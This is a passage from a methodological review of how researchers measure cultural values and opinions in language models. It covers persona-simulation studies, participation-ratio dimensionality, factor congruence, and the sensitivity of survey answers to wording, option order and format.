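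Ye and colleagues (2025) started from value words instead of survey questions in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. From text that models had generated, they built a value system with five factors, each a group of related values. Some of the estimates below are also about five, but they count patterns across simulated people with a different formula, so the agreement does not support either result.

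### From correlations to a count

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of questions, with 1s on the diagonal because each question correlates perfectly with itself. To find the main patterns, a researcher rescales each question to a variance of 1 and looks for the weighted sum of answers that varies most across respondents. (The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) The variance of this weighted sum is the first eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The p eigenvalues for p questions add up to p.

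If three questions have eigenvalues of 2.4, 0.4 and 0.2, one pattern accounts for 80 percent of the variance, so the questions measure nearly the same thing. If the eigenvalues are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the questions are almost unrelated.

Researchers turn eigenvalues into a count of dimensions in several ways. One is to set a variance threshold and count how many patterns it takes to reach that share of the variance, often 80 percent. An 80 percent threshold gives one dimension for the first example and three for the second. Raising it to 90 percent would give two for the first example.

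Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from tables of unrelated random numbers of the same size, and keeps only the patterns whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. With 15 unrelated questions, chance produces a largest eigenvalue of about 1.8 for 100 respondents, but only about 1.06 for 12,000.

The participation ratio needs no cut-off:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

For the first example it is 3² / (2.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 9 / 5.96, or 1.51. For the second it is 9 / 3.08, or 2.92. It ranges from 1, when all the questions are perfectly correlated, to p, when none are correlated.

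For a correlation matrix, the formula has a simpler form. The eigenvalues add up to p, so the numerator is p². The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. The diagonal contributes p to that sum, and the other p(p − 1) entries contribute p(p − 1)m, where m is the mean squared correlation between different questions. Therefore

PR = p² / (p + p(p − 1)m) = p / (1 + (p − 1)m)

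For a given number of questions, the participation ratio thus depends on how strongly the questions correlate on average, not on how they group. Suppose 15 questions form five unrelated groups of three, and people give identical answers within each group. The participation ratio is 5, the same as the number of groups. Now suppose instead that every pair of the 15 questions correlates at 0.38. The ratio is again about 5, but there is one strong common pattern, with 42 percent of the variance, and 14 weak ones of equal size. Reaching 80 percent of the variance takes 4 patterns in the first case and 11 in the second. So a participation ratio of 5 does not mean that a researcher could name five underlying attitudes.

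### Simulated people matched to real ones

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared simulated people with the real people they were based on. They drew 500 people from each of 28 countries in Round 11 of the European Social Survey and wrote a persona prompt for each of the 14,000. The prompt listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the person's own answers to 21 questions about personal values, based on Schwartz's work. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as that person, 15 other survey questions on trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate, religion and life satisfaction. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not match their answers to earlier ones.

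The participation ratios in the table come from the 12,442 people with valid answers to all 15 questions from all three sources. The typical correlations follow from the formula above and are the square root of m. The variances are averages over the 15 questions, in units of the variance of human answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
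| Typical correlation between questions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Total variance of answers | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The simulated people's answers had about half the effective dimensionality of the real people's. The result barely changed when Suchecki and Florès applied survey weights or left out people with incomplete personas.

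A general narrowing of the answers does not explain the difference. Gemini had the lowest participation ratio even though its answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, including all three on social trust. The ratio can be low even when answers to each question vary widely, because it depends on whether answers to different questions move together.

The researchers measured how much the persona determines each answer by fitting a regression on the 31 attributes and testing it on people left out of the fit. The attributes explained 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. The difference was especially large for the statement that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. For this statement, the variance predictable from the persona was 1.22 times the total variance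 of the human answers in each model, and 0.23 times that total in people. Two thirds of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini came from one attribute, how much the person valued doing what they were told and following rules.

The earlier study of simulated Singaporeans left open whether a model gives each persona the typical answer for similar people. The matched design partly supports this idea. A regression estimated the typical answer for each person, and the models' answers correlated with that estimate at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. The models' answers correlated less with those of the actual person behind each persona, at 0.28 and 0.26. But a correlation of 0.59 is far from perfect, and on obedience both models exaggerated the differences between personas. The models seem to give typical answers according to their own associations,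 which only partly match the human ones.

Sampling the model repeatedly did not restore the missing variety. GPT-5-mini answered three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variance between its repeated answers was 12 percent of the variance in people's answers that the attributes don't explain.

### Which attributes the answers depend on

Country accounted for 32 percent of what the regression could predict in people's answers, but only 14 percent in Gemini's and 9 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Personal values accounted for 37 percent in people's answers, 53 percent in Gemini's and 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's. This is a serious problem for a cultural probe, since GPT-5-mini will give more similar answers for two personas from different countries with the same stated values than two such people would give, because country affects people's answers in ways the 21 value questions do not capture.

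The same few values also influenced many different answers. "Understanding different people" was among GPT-5-mini's three most influential attributes for eight of the 15 questions, including those on trust, immigration, redistribution and climate. If one attribute raises the answers to eight questions, those answers will correlate across personas, and the participation ratio will fall. Suchecki and Florès suggest that this explains the low dimensionality. Reliance on fewer attributes per question is an unlikely explanation, because the effective number of attributes behind an answer, averaged over the 15 questions, was about 7 to 8 for the models and 6 for people.

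The regression shows only an association, so the researchers ran a masking test on GPT-5-mini. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that had best predicted the model's answers. In one version they deleted those lines from the prompt, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded". The share of variance that the persona explained fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with "not recorded". The model's answers therefore depended on these attributes, and the shorter prompt was not the main cause of the drop.

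After the three attributes were deleted, the remaining 28 took over part of their role. The variance they explained on their own rose from 0.184 with the full prompt to 0.230, which made up for about a fifth of what the three had contributed. The answers also became more uniform with less information, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent. The effect of the deletion differed widely between questions. The persona's influence on answers about loyalty towards leaders fell to about a tenth of its original level, while its influence on answers about interest in politics grew by half from a very low level.

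The masking test shows which attributes affect GPT-5-mini's answers to individual questions. It is weaker evidence about why answers to different questions vary together, because the researchers withheld different attributes for different questions. A direct test would be to remove one widely used value from every prompt and recompute the participation ratio.

The layout of the prompt may also matter. The 21 values always came last, immediately before the question. A model that gives more weight to recent text would rely more on values and less on country for that reason alone.

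### Measurement error in the human answers

The comparison of 9.67 with about 5 does not correct for random error in the human answers. People misread questions, hesitate between neighbouring options and answer differently on another day. Such errors weaken the correlations between questions, which raises the participation ratio, so some of the extra dimensions in the human data may be noise.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. The reliability of a question, ρ, is the share of its variance that would persist if the same people answered again. If all questions have the same reliability and the errors on different questions are independent, the observed correlation between two questions is ρ times the true one. The mean squared correlation then needs dividing by ρ²:

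corrected PR = p / (1 + (p − 1)m / ρ²)

For the human answers, p is 15 and m is about 0.039. Correcting for a reliability of 0.7 lowers the participation ratio from 9.67 to about 7.1. Correcting for a reliability of 0.5 lowers it to about 4.7, which is below the uncorrected figure for either model.

The models' figures need the same correction. GPT-5-mini's repeated answers had an average reliability of 0.825, which lowers its participation ratio from 5.31 to about 4.1. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, so its repeated answers should be nearly identical and its figure needs little correction. On these assumptions, the human figure would drop to Gemini's if the human answers had a reliability of about 0.53, and to GPT-5-mini's if they had a reliability of about 0.45.

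These corrected figures were calculated from published numbers and do not appear in the paper. Suchecki and Florès treat reliability separately from dimensionality and correct only the predictability results for it. They acknowledge that the participation ratio cannot show whether the variation missing from the models is stable differences between people or measurement error. The survey data do not show how reliable the 15 answers were.

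It is well established that these two models' answers depend far more on the persona's attributes than people's answers depend on their own. If people's answers had a reliability of 0.7, the attributes would explain 27 percent of the variance in them, against 88 percent for GPT-5-mini. For a typical question, human reliability would have to be as low as 0.22 to close that gap. It is likely, though less certain, that the models' answers also have lower dimensionality, but a ratio of two to one probably overstates the difference.

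The models' answers lack both noise and the stable opinions that people's 31 attributes do not predict. Even a perfect simulation of the typical answer would leave these opinions out, so its participation ratio could be well below 9.67. A fairer standard would be the ratio for the regression's predictions of the human answers. If the models' ratios were below that too, their answers would combine attitudes in fewer ways than typical answers do.

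### Counts across models and across situations

In *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the rows of the table are different models' default answers, without personas. The researchers wrote 42 scenarios in which several people have a claim to the same thing. In one, A gives B some wild grass, and B weaves it into an intricate rabbit. For each scenario, 108 people recruited in China and 24 models divided 100 points among the claimants. Each model answered every scenario five times.

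The researchers looked for the main patterns in each group separately. It took 18 patterns to account for 80 percent of the variance among people and 14 among models. This difference is much smaller than in the matched persona study, but the two results are hard to compare because that study used a participation ratio instead of a variance threshold.

The figure of 14 is also less reliable than it looks, because the 120 model responses come from only 24 models. Responses from different models were on average 1.8 times as far apart as repeated responses from the same model. If every model had repeated itself exactly, the data could have contained at most 23 independent patterns, however many ways of judging ownership the models had learned. The data from the 108 people could have contained up to 55, the most the answers allowed.

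People and models differed more clearly in how much their responses varied than in the number of patterns. Along the 18 main human patterns, model responses had only 33 percent as much variance as human responses, although this comparison somewhat favours people because these are the patterns on which they vary most. People split into distinct camps in 14 scenarios and models in 5, with no scenario in common. In a scenario about a tent that a couple had shared, one group of people gave the original buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all of them, while the models converged on 70, between the two groups.

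*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study from Pennsylvania State University, used situations as the rows of its ratings table. The researchers wrote 270 short scenarios for 15 emotions, such as a recent event that made the reader feel a certain way. They asked 72 Americans and eight models to rate each situation on 17 scales, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The people's ratings and the models' ratings each had at most six effective dimensions.

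Models still rated situations involving the same emotion more alike than people did and placed different emotions further apart, so a researcher could identify a situation's emotion far more accurately from a model's ratings than from people's. Two sets of answers can therefore have the same number of dimensions while one falls into tight clusters and the other spreads out evenly. The study also shows that models do not produce fewer dimensions in every task. A model can describe situations that differ in obvious ways along as many dimensions as people do. The shortage in the matched persona study concerned differences between people.

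### Over-coherent answers

Psychology questionnaires group questions into subscales, each meant to measure one thing. If a model treats related but distinct subscales as the same, its answers are too coherent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models for this, using 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 attributes such as age, role and sector. The questions concern work, so the results bear on how models simulate people and only indirectly on culture.

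To check whether subscales stay distinct, the researchers took each pair and divided the average correlation between questions from different subscales by the average correlation between questions from the same subscale. By a common convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the two subscales cannot be told apart. A third of the pairs exceeded this limit among the real employees, compared with an average of two thirds among the simulated ones. On all four questionnaires, one general factor also accounted for more of the variation the questions shared among simulated employees than among real ones, so a simulated employee who scored well on one quality tended to score well on all of them.

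One possible explanation is that a model classifies a profile as "conscientious" or "hardworking" and answers every question to match. Another is that it picks an option early and repeats it. The models answered all 68 questions in a single reply, so later answers could depend on earlier ones, which may have made the answers more coherent. This cannot be the full explanation, because Suchecki and Florès asked each question in a separate conversation and still found correlations that were too strong.

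#### Does the factor structure match?

A factor loading measures how strongly a question reflects an underlying factor. To compare the factors in two sets of answers, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, which is the cosine between the two lists of loadings (the measure used earlier for word vectors). Values near 1, which suggest strong agreement, can arise by chance. If all the questions load on a factor in the same direction, the cosine stays high even with the questions shuffled. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the questions 500 times for each model and compared the real coefficient with the shuffled ones.

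| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

In the last two rows, a few models for which the factor analysis failed are counted as no better than chance. For work performance, seven such models are left out. Work engagement has the highest coefficient of the four, yet ten models did no better on it than shuffled questions. Only the work performance questionnaire gives convincing evidence that the models reproduced the human factors. A congruence of 0.8 or more therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the congruence expected by chance.

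#### A baseline without a language model

The researchers combined five comparisons with the human data into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparisons covered the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the reliability of a scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between groups. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.814.

For comparison, the researchers built a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how common each answer is and how the questions correlate, without any information about what the questions mean. Fitted to the 163 employees outside the sample, it scored 0.824. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886, but they had an advantage because they were part of the data used as the standard. When the researchers set aside 53 employees and scored them against the rest, the result was 0.825.

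The copula needs human answers to the same questions, while a language model needs only the profiles. The results therefore show that the models add little for a researcher who already has answers from about 160 people, but they may still help one who has none. Which of the two scores higher also depends on the weight given to each comparison. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, the best model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

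A classifier trained to tell simulated employees from real ones succeeded almost perfectly for every model, but could not distinguish the copula's output from real answers. A model's individual respondents can therefore be easy to recognise as artificial even when the model scores well on the five summary comparisons.

### How the design changes the count

Several features of a study can change the number of dimensions measured even when the attitudes are the same. The simplest is the number of questions. If the average squared correlations in the matched persona study stayed the same, the participation ratios would be 4.3 for people and 3.2 for Gemini with 5 questions, 9.7 and 5.0 with 15, and 18.7 and 6.5 with 68. A short questionnaire therefore makes people and models look more alike than a long one would, and counts from questionnaires of different lengths aren't comparable.

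The participation ratio also depends on the choice of questions. Three of the 15 questions in the matched study ask whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful. Replacing two of them with questions about unrelated topics would probably raise the ratio for people, and might raise it for the models too.

With few respondents, unrelated questions correlate by chance. Their mean squared correlation is about 1/(n − 1) for n respondents, so 15 unrelated questions asked of 30 people would have a participation ratio of about 10 instead of 15. This error is negligible with 12,442 people, but researchers running a pilot study with a few dozen personas could easily mistake it for a real pattern. The error affects weak correlations most, so a small sample also tends to hide a difference between people and models.

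Respondents may also have habits that affect all their answers. Some people agree with most statements, and some prefer the ends of a scale. Suppose 15 opinions are unrelated, but a habit of choosing high numbers accounts for 20 percent of the variance in the answers to each question. The answers to every pair of questions will then correlate at 0.20, and the participation ratio will be 9.6, almost exactly the human figure in the matched study. If the habit accounts for 38 percent, the ratio falls to 5.0, close to Gemini's.

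An answering habit can affect correlations only if it differs between respondents, because shifting everyone's answers by the same amount leaves correlations unchanged. The model's habit could differ by persona in the matched study, where each prompt contained a person's answers to 21 value questions. If the model gave stronger answers on all topics for people who had chosen "very much like me" for nearly everything, some of the correlations would reflect how those people used the scale. Wording some questions in reverse, so that agreement indicates the opposite preference, helps to detect this.

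A program that answered all 15 questions at random would have a participation ratio of 15, well above the human 9.67, so a higher ratio does not mean a better simulation. The ratio is informative only alongside evidence that the answers resemble those of real people in other respects.

### Why the count does not limit what a model has learned

A low dimension count describes the answers collected, and the same model can produce other answers. Suppose a persona prompt states only whether the person is a man or a woman, and the model runs at a temperature of 0. It will give just two sets of answers, one for men and one for women. All the variation lies along a single line, so the participation ratio is 1, whatever the model has learned about men and women in different countries. For the same reason, if the prompt instead gives only a country, chosen from 28, the answers can vary along at most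 27 dimensions. More attributes allow more patterns, but the count still depends on which attributes the researcher supplies and how the model uses them.

In the Lithuanian study, adding the full profile to a prompt that described a generic employee raised the models' overall score by an average of 0.18. Only the prompt changed, so the closer match with human answers must have come from associations already in the weights. But extra detail does not always help. Suchecki and Florès cite a large study in which simulated people based on more than 500 of a person's own answers were no more accurate than those based on demographic facts alone (0.748 against 0.746).

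A persona prompt can also hide what a model has learned about disagreement, because the model may give the majority answer nearly every time, as in the earlier death penalty example. If every simulated Nigerian chooses obedience as an important quality for children, the samples cannot show what Nigerians who do not choose it tend to believe about other things. Asking the same model what share of Nigerians who do not choose obedience are religious could show whether it has learned how the two attitudes are related.

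It is unclear at which stage of training the variety disappears. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence from an American survey panel that models with only pretraining gave answer distributions closer to people's than their post-trained versions did. If so, post-training suppresses variety that the pretrained weights could still produce. But *Too Categorical to be Human* reports that one family of models already separated emotions sharply before post-training, and that different kinds of post-training left this unchanged. Both findings may be right, since one concerns the spread of opinions and the other the separation of emotions.

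A dimension count from survey answers also covers only the topics in the survey. It does not extend to the dimensions researchers find in a model's activations, or to music or painting, where models distort the structure of people's tastes in ways a later section describes.

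## Tests of whether the answers survive a change of wording

Suppose a chat model answers "very important" when a survey question asks about obedience. It may have learned from its training text that people value obedience. It may also have given that answer because it was the first option on the list, because the prompt left no room for "it depends", or because random sampling picked an unlikely word. The recorded answer is the same in each case, so to tell these causes apart, researchers vary the order of the options, the scale, the wording and the random draw, and check whether the answer changes.

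A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher claims. A model that always picks the first option will answer a question about obedience the same way as long as the options stay in the same order, but its answers don't measure its attitude to obedience. A probe can therefore pass tests of reliability and still be invalid, though failing them can disqualify it.

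### Forced political tests

Much of the early evidence came from tests of political views. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that uses 62 propositions to place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

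Without an instruction to choose an answer, the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often didn't pick one. Three of the four GPT versions never picked one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one 76 percent of the time. The researchers read 100 of the responses that didn't pick an answer. Of these, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces arguments for both sides with a single position.

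Small changes of wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5's answer on whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral switched from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. Each model's overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

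Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends continued use of the forced test partly because models lean the same way on different questionnaires. That is a fair reason to trust the general direction, though not the exact coordinates. But if the other questionnaires also force a choice, their agreement cannot rule out a bias caused by forcing one.

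### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report the broadest test of cultural surveys. They examined three assumptions using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs of each query.

Stability is the assumption that a measured cultural preference reflects the model rather than the format of the question. In one study, researchers gave models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the four options, and asked for either the option's number or its full text. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of the 15 countries in the comparison had a standard deviation of 0.114. The shifts caused by format were often larger, so reversing the options can move a model's answers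 further than a typical country is from the average.

The researchers also tested stability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, producing pairs such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. The five models then rated the letters while Khan and colleagues varied four things:

- whether the models compared two letters or rated each one separately
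- whether they had to give reasons
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Thirteen of the 24 combinations of change and dimension showed a significant effect at p < 0.01. Ratings on long-term orientation and indulgence were each sensitive to three of the four changes, and ratings on power distance only to the change of scale.

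These changes are more substantial than reversing a list of options. A career coach may reasonably judge a letter differently than an applicant would, and people also rate things differently when they see them side by side. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts prompts as equivalent only if they keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. By that definition, reversing the options is the cleanest test of reliability, and the hiring results mainly show that a preference measured in one task may not carry over to another. It is also unclear which format should be the standard. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) suggests that a prompt asking for reasons before the answer is closer to how people use chat models.

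Extrapolability is the assumption that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's 24 questions as if they were people from those countries. An algorithm grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare the groupings. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with many.

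The real survey scores of the 65 countries showed the same pattern. The result is therefore a good reason not to judge any culture by one or two dimensions, but it is not evidence of a fault specific to models. Part of the rise also comes from the method itself, because a grouping by five dimensions uses most of the same data as a grouping by six.

Khan and colleagues tested steerability, the assumption that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They tried a persona prompt for each of the 15 countries and a second prompt that a program had optimised using half of the questions and their real answers. They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between two countries. The ratio was 6.14 for the persona prompt and 1.94 for the optimised one. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population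 than a model told to imitate it.

That comparison probably favours the countries. Each country is probably represented by its average answer, and averages can be close together while no single answer is close to any of them. On a four-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a single answer has to be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Two countries that average 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 apart, but the nearest possible answer is 0.12 away from either, so a real citizen's answer would also be farther from both countries than they are from each other. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that much of the mismatch depended on the prompt.

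#### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also retested the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. They asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. Its answers ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but when they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

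The published exchange rates between lives therefore describe choices GPT-4o made when it could not call the options equal. It may still favor some countries when it can. Post-training may have taught it to say that all lives have the same value, and a neutral option can hide a weak preference. Tasks that do not mention the value of lives would help show whether it has such a preference.

Khan and colleagues accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases, and they do not claim that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid. They recommend registering the design in advance, because a researcher who tries several formats can otherwise report only the one that gave the most striking result.

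### Separating signal from noise

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. Suppose they score several models from 0 to 1 on how much they favour obedience. The variance between models is 0.04, the variance from wording (which affects each model differently) is 0.05, and the variance from random sampling is 0.01. All three figures are invented. With one prompt and one draw, the total is 0.10, so differences between models account for 40 percent of it. With W wordings and D draws of each, the share is

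signal share = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05/W + 0.01/(W × D))

| Design | Answers per model | Signal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 draw | 1 | 40% |
| 1 wording, 100 draws | 100 | 44% |
| 10 wordings, 10 draws each | 100 | 89% |
| 100 wordings, 1 draw each | 100 | 99% |

Repeating one prompt 100 times barely makes the measurement more reliable, because every repetition contains the same wording error. Psychologists use the term "generalizability coefficient" for the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines versions of it for studies that average over models and prompts.

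Asking more questions does not reduce the error from the prompt if all the questions use the same prompt. In simulations by Messing, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed while this error stayed the same.

The effect of wording can also be small. In Messing's own tests, wording contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance in safety ratings, where the choice of judging model mattered most, and less than 3 percent in a multiple-choice knowledge test. Value questions are probably more sensitive to wording because they have no correct answer that a model would give regardless of how they are phrased.

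#### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging reduces errors that differ between wordings, but not a bias that all the wordings share. Suppose a model would score 0.50 on obedience if the order of the options had no effect, but every prompt lists the obedient option first, which adds 0.15. The average over ten wordings will be near 0.65, and using 1,000 wordings will bring it closer to 0.65, not to 0.50. Showing the options in both orders and averaging the results would remove the bias if position has an equal and opposite effect in each order.

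A shared bias can look like signal. If position adds 0.15 for one model and 0.02 for another, the variance between models goes up, which raises the signal share. The same can happen when every prompt is in English, or when no prompt lets the model decline to choose.

### A pass mark for noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied this reasoning to the Inglehart–Welzel map. They put the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used to 12 models. Nine were open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question came with 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The researchers also ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds (numbers that fix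 a program's random draws). For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_wording) / σ_models

Each σ is a standard deviation, and σ_models measures how far the models' average answers to the question differ. A ratio of up to 1 passes.

Of the 117 pairs of model and question with enough valid answers, 49 failed (42 percent), and 14 had a ratio above 2. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, GPT-4o mini on two and Qwen2.5-3B on none, so larger models are not always more consistent. Answers on abortion were the least reliable. The index built from qualities in children, which includes obedience, was the most reliable, with a median ratio of 0.

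The Western default broadly survived changes of wording. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in the half associated with self-expression values, but their exact positions were much less certain. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

#### What failing the pass mark means

The pass mark is strict in that its formula adds σ_seed and σ_wording. When sources of noise are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(σ_seed² + σ_wording²), which is smaller than the sum. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. Recalculating the ratios from their published values with the square root leaves about 37 failures, just under a third of the pairs.

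The ratio also applies only to a single draw from a single prompt. In the invented example above, the standard deviations are 0.10 for sampling, 0.22 for wording and 0.20 between models, which gives a ratio of 1.6, a clear failure. Yet an average over ten wordings with ten draws each would be 89 percent signal. A ratio above 1 is a good reason to distrust a single answer, but an average over many wordings can still be reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad's advice to leave questions that fail this test out of cultural claims therefore seems too strict for studies that use such averages.

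The denominator is also a problem because it depends on which models are in the study. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer to a question, σ_models would be tiny, and a little noise would produce a failure. The spread between countries would be a better denominator for deciding whether a model resembles Sweden or Egypt.

A low ratio can also hide instability. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so widely on this question. Nguyen and Ahmad state that their ratio tests reliability and cannot show that a stable answer reflects culture.

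#### Refusals

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. Counted as zero variation, these refusals would have ranked among the most reliable answers in the study, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded them. Excluding them is a serious loss for a cultural probe, because attitudes to sex, abortion and the nation are among those that differ most between countries.

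Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results worse. When AceGPT-7B refused some prompts about how important God is, the researchers first tried "the role of God". This wording gave a median ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording.

### Closed and open questions

Researchers could avoid the problems of multiple-choice formats by letting models answer freely. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared the two approaches on GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked the models to answer as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions. They used four formats: the original options, the options in reverse order, an open question with an instruction to take a clear stance, and an open question that invited a free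 answer. GPT-4o then assigned each open answer to the nearest survey option. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these assignments and agreed with about 96 percent.

The table shows how closely the answers to the ten map questions matched the survey when the prompts were in English. The scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. They are averages over the five models, calculated from the published results.

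| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69 | 73 | 59 |
| Reversed options | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Open, clear stance required | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Open, free answer | 72 | 72 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when nothing forces their answers. The evidence for this is weak. Across all three countries, free answers scored about 3 points higher than the original options. With only ten questions, a single completely wrong answer lowers the score by 10 points. The researchers also report that the original format scored best in 13 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the score and language, but with four formats, it would be best in 25 percent by chance. The local-language scores for Bangladesh on these ten questions are also doubtful, because in the paper's first version they largely repeat the English scores shifted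 by one column.

Kabir and colleagues first correlated each model's six scores for a country on Hofstede's questions with the survey's scores. Only open formats gave statistically significant results, but in English just three of 60 correlations were significant, as many as chance would produce at the 5 percent level. In Bengali, nine of the ten correlations from open formats were negative. They then compared the three countries on one dimension at a time. Closed formats gave significant positive correlations in 33 percent of cases and open formats in 58 percent, but random scores would put three countries in the right order one time in six.

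The study's evidence that format matters is stronger than its evidence that open questions are more accurate. Reversing the options lowered DeepSeek-R1's score for Germany by 15 points and raised Mistral's by 10, but the average across models changed by less than 2 points, so the average alone would not have shown either change.

When the questions were open, about 5 to 7 percent of answers for Germany and the United States fitted none of the options, such as the answer that a person's relationship with God is a private matter. No answers for Bangladesh did this. Kabir and colleagues suggest that these answers reflect values common in Germany and the United States. That is possible, but a stronger test would compare how often these answers appear with how often real Germans and Americans decline to answer.

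### When the answers hold steady

Other results look much more stable. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state what percentage of people would choose each option on 144 WVS questions. The prompt named no country. They scored how closely the stated percentages matched the survey results for each of 66 countries and regions. They repeated this after shuffling the options, giving three worked examples instead of five, or changing the percentages in those examples. The correlations between the new country scores and the original ones ranged from 0.966 to 0.998.

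This is good evidence that a ranking of countries by similarity to a model can survive changes in prompt format. But the ranking can survive even if the model's default answers are unstable, for three reasons. Each country's score averages 144 questions, so a shift towards agreement on one question can cancel a shift towards disagreement on another. A correlation across countries also ignores changes that affect every country's score equally. And both sets of scores use the same survey answers, so a country with unusual opinions will tend to score low with either version of the prompt.

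Asking a model to state percentages may produce steadier answers than asking it to choose one option. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 52 percent and "disagree" 48 percent, and a new wording reverses the two figures. At a temperature of 0, the chosen answer changes from "agree" to "disagree". If the model instead stated percentages that matched these probabilities, each would move by only 4 points.

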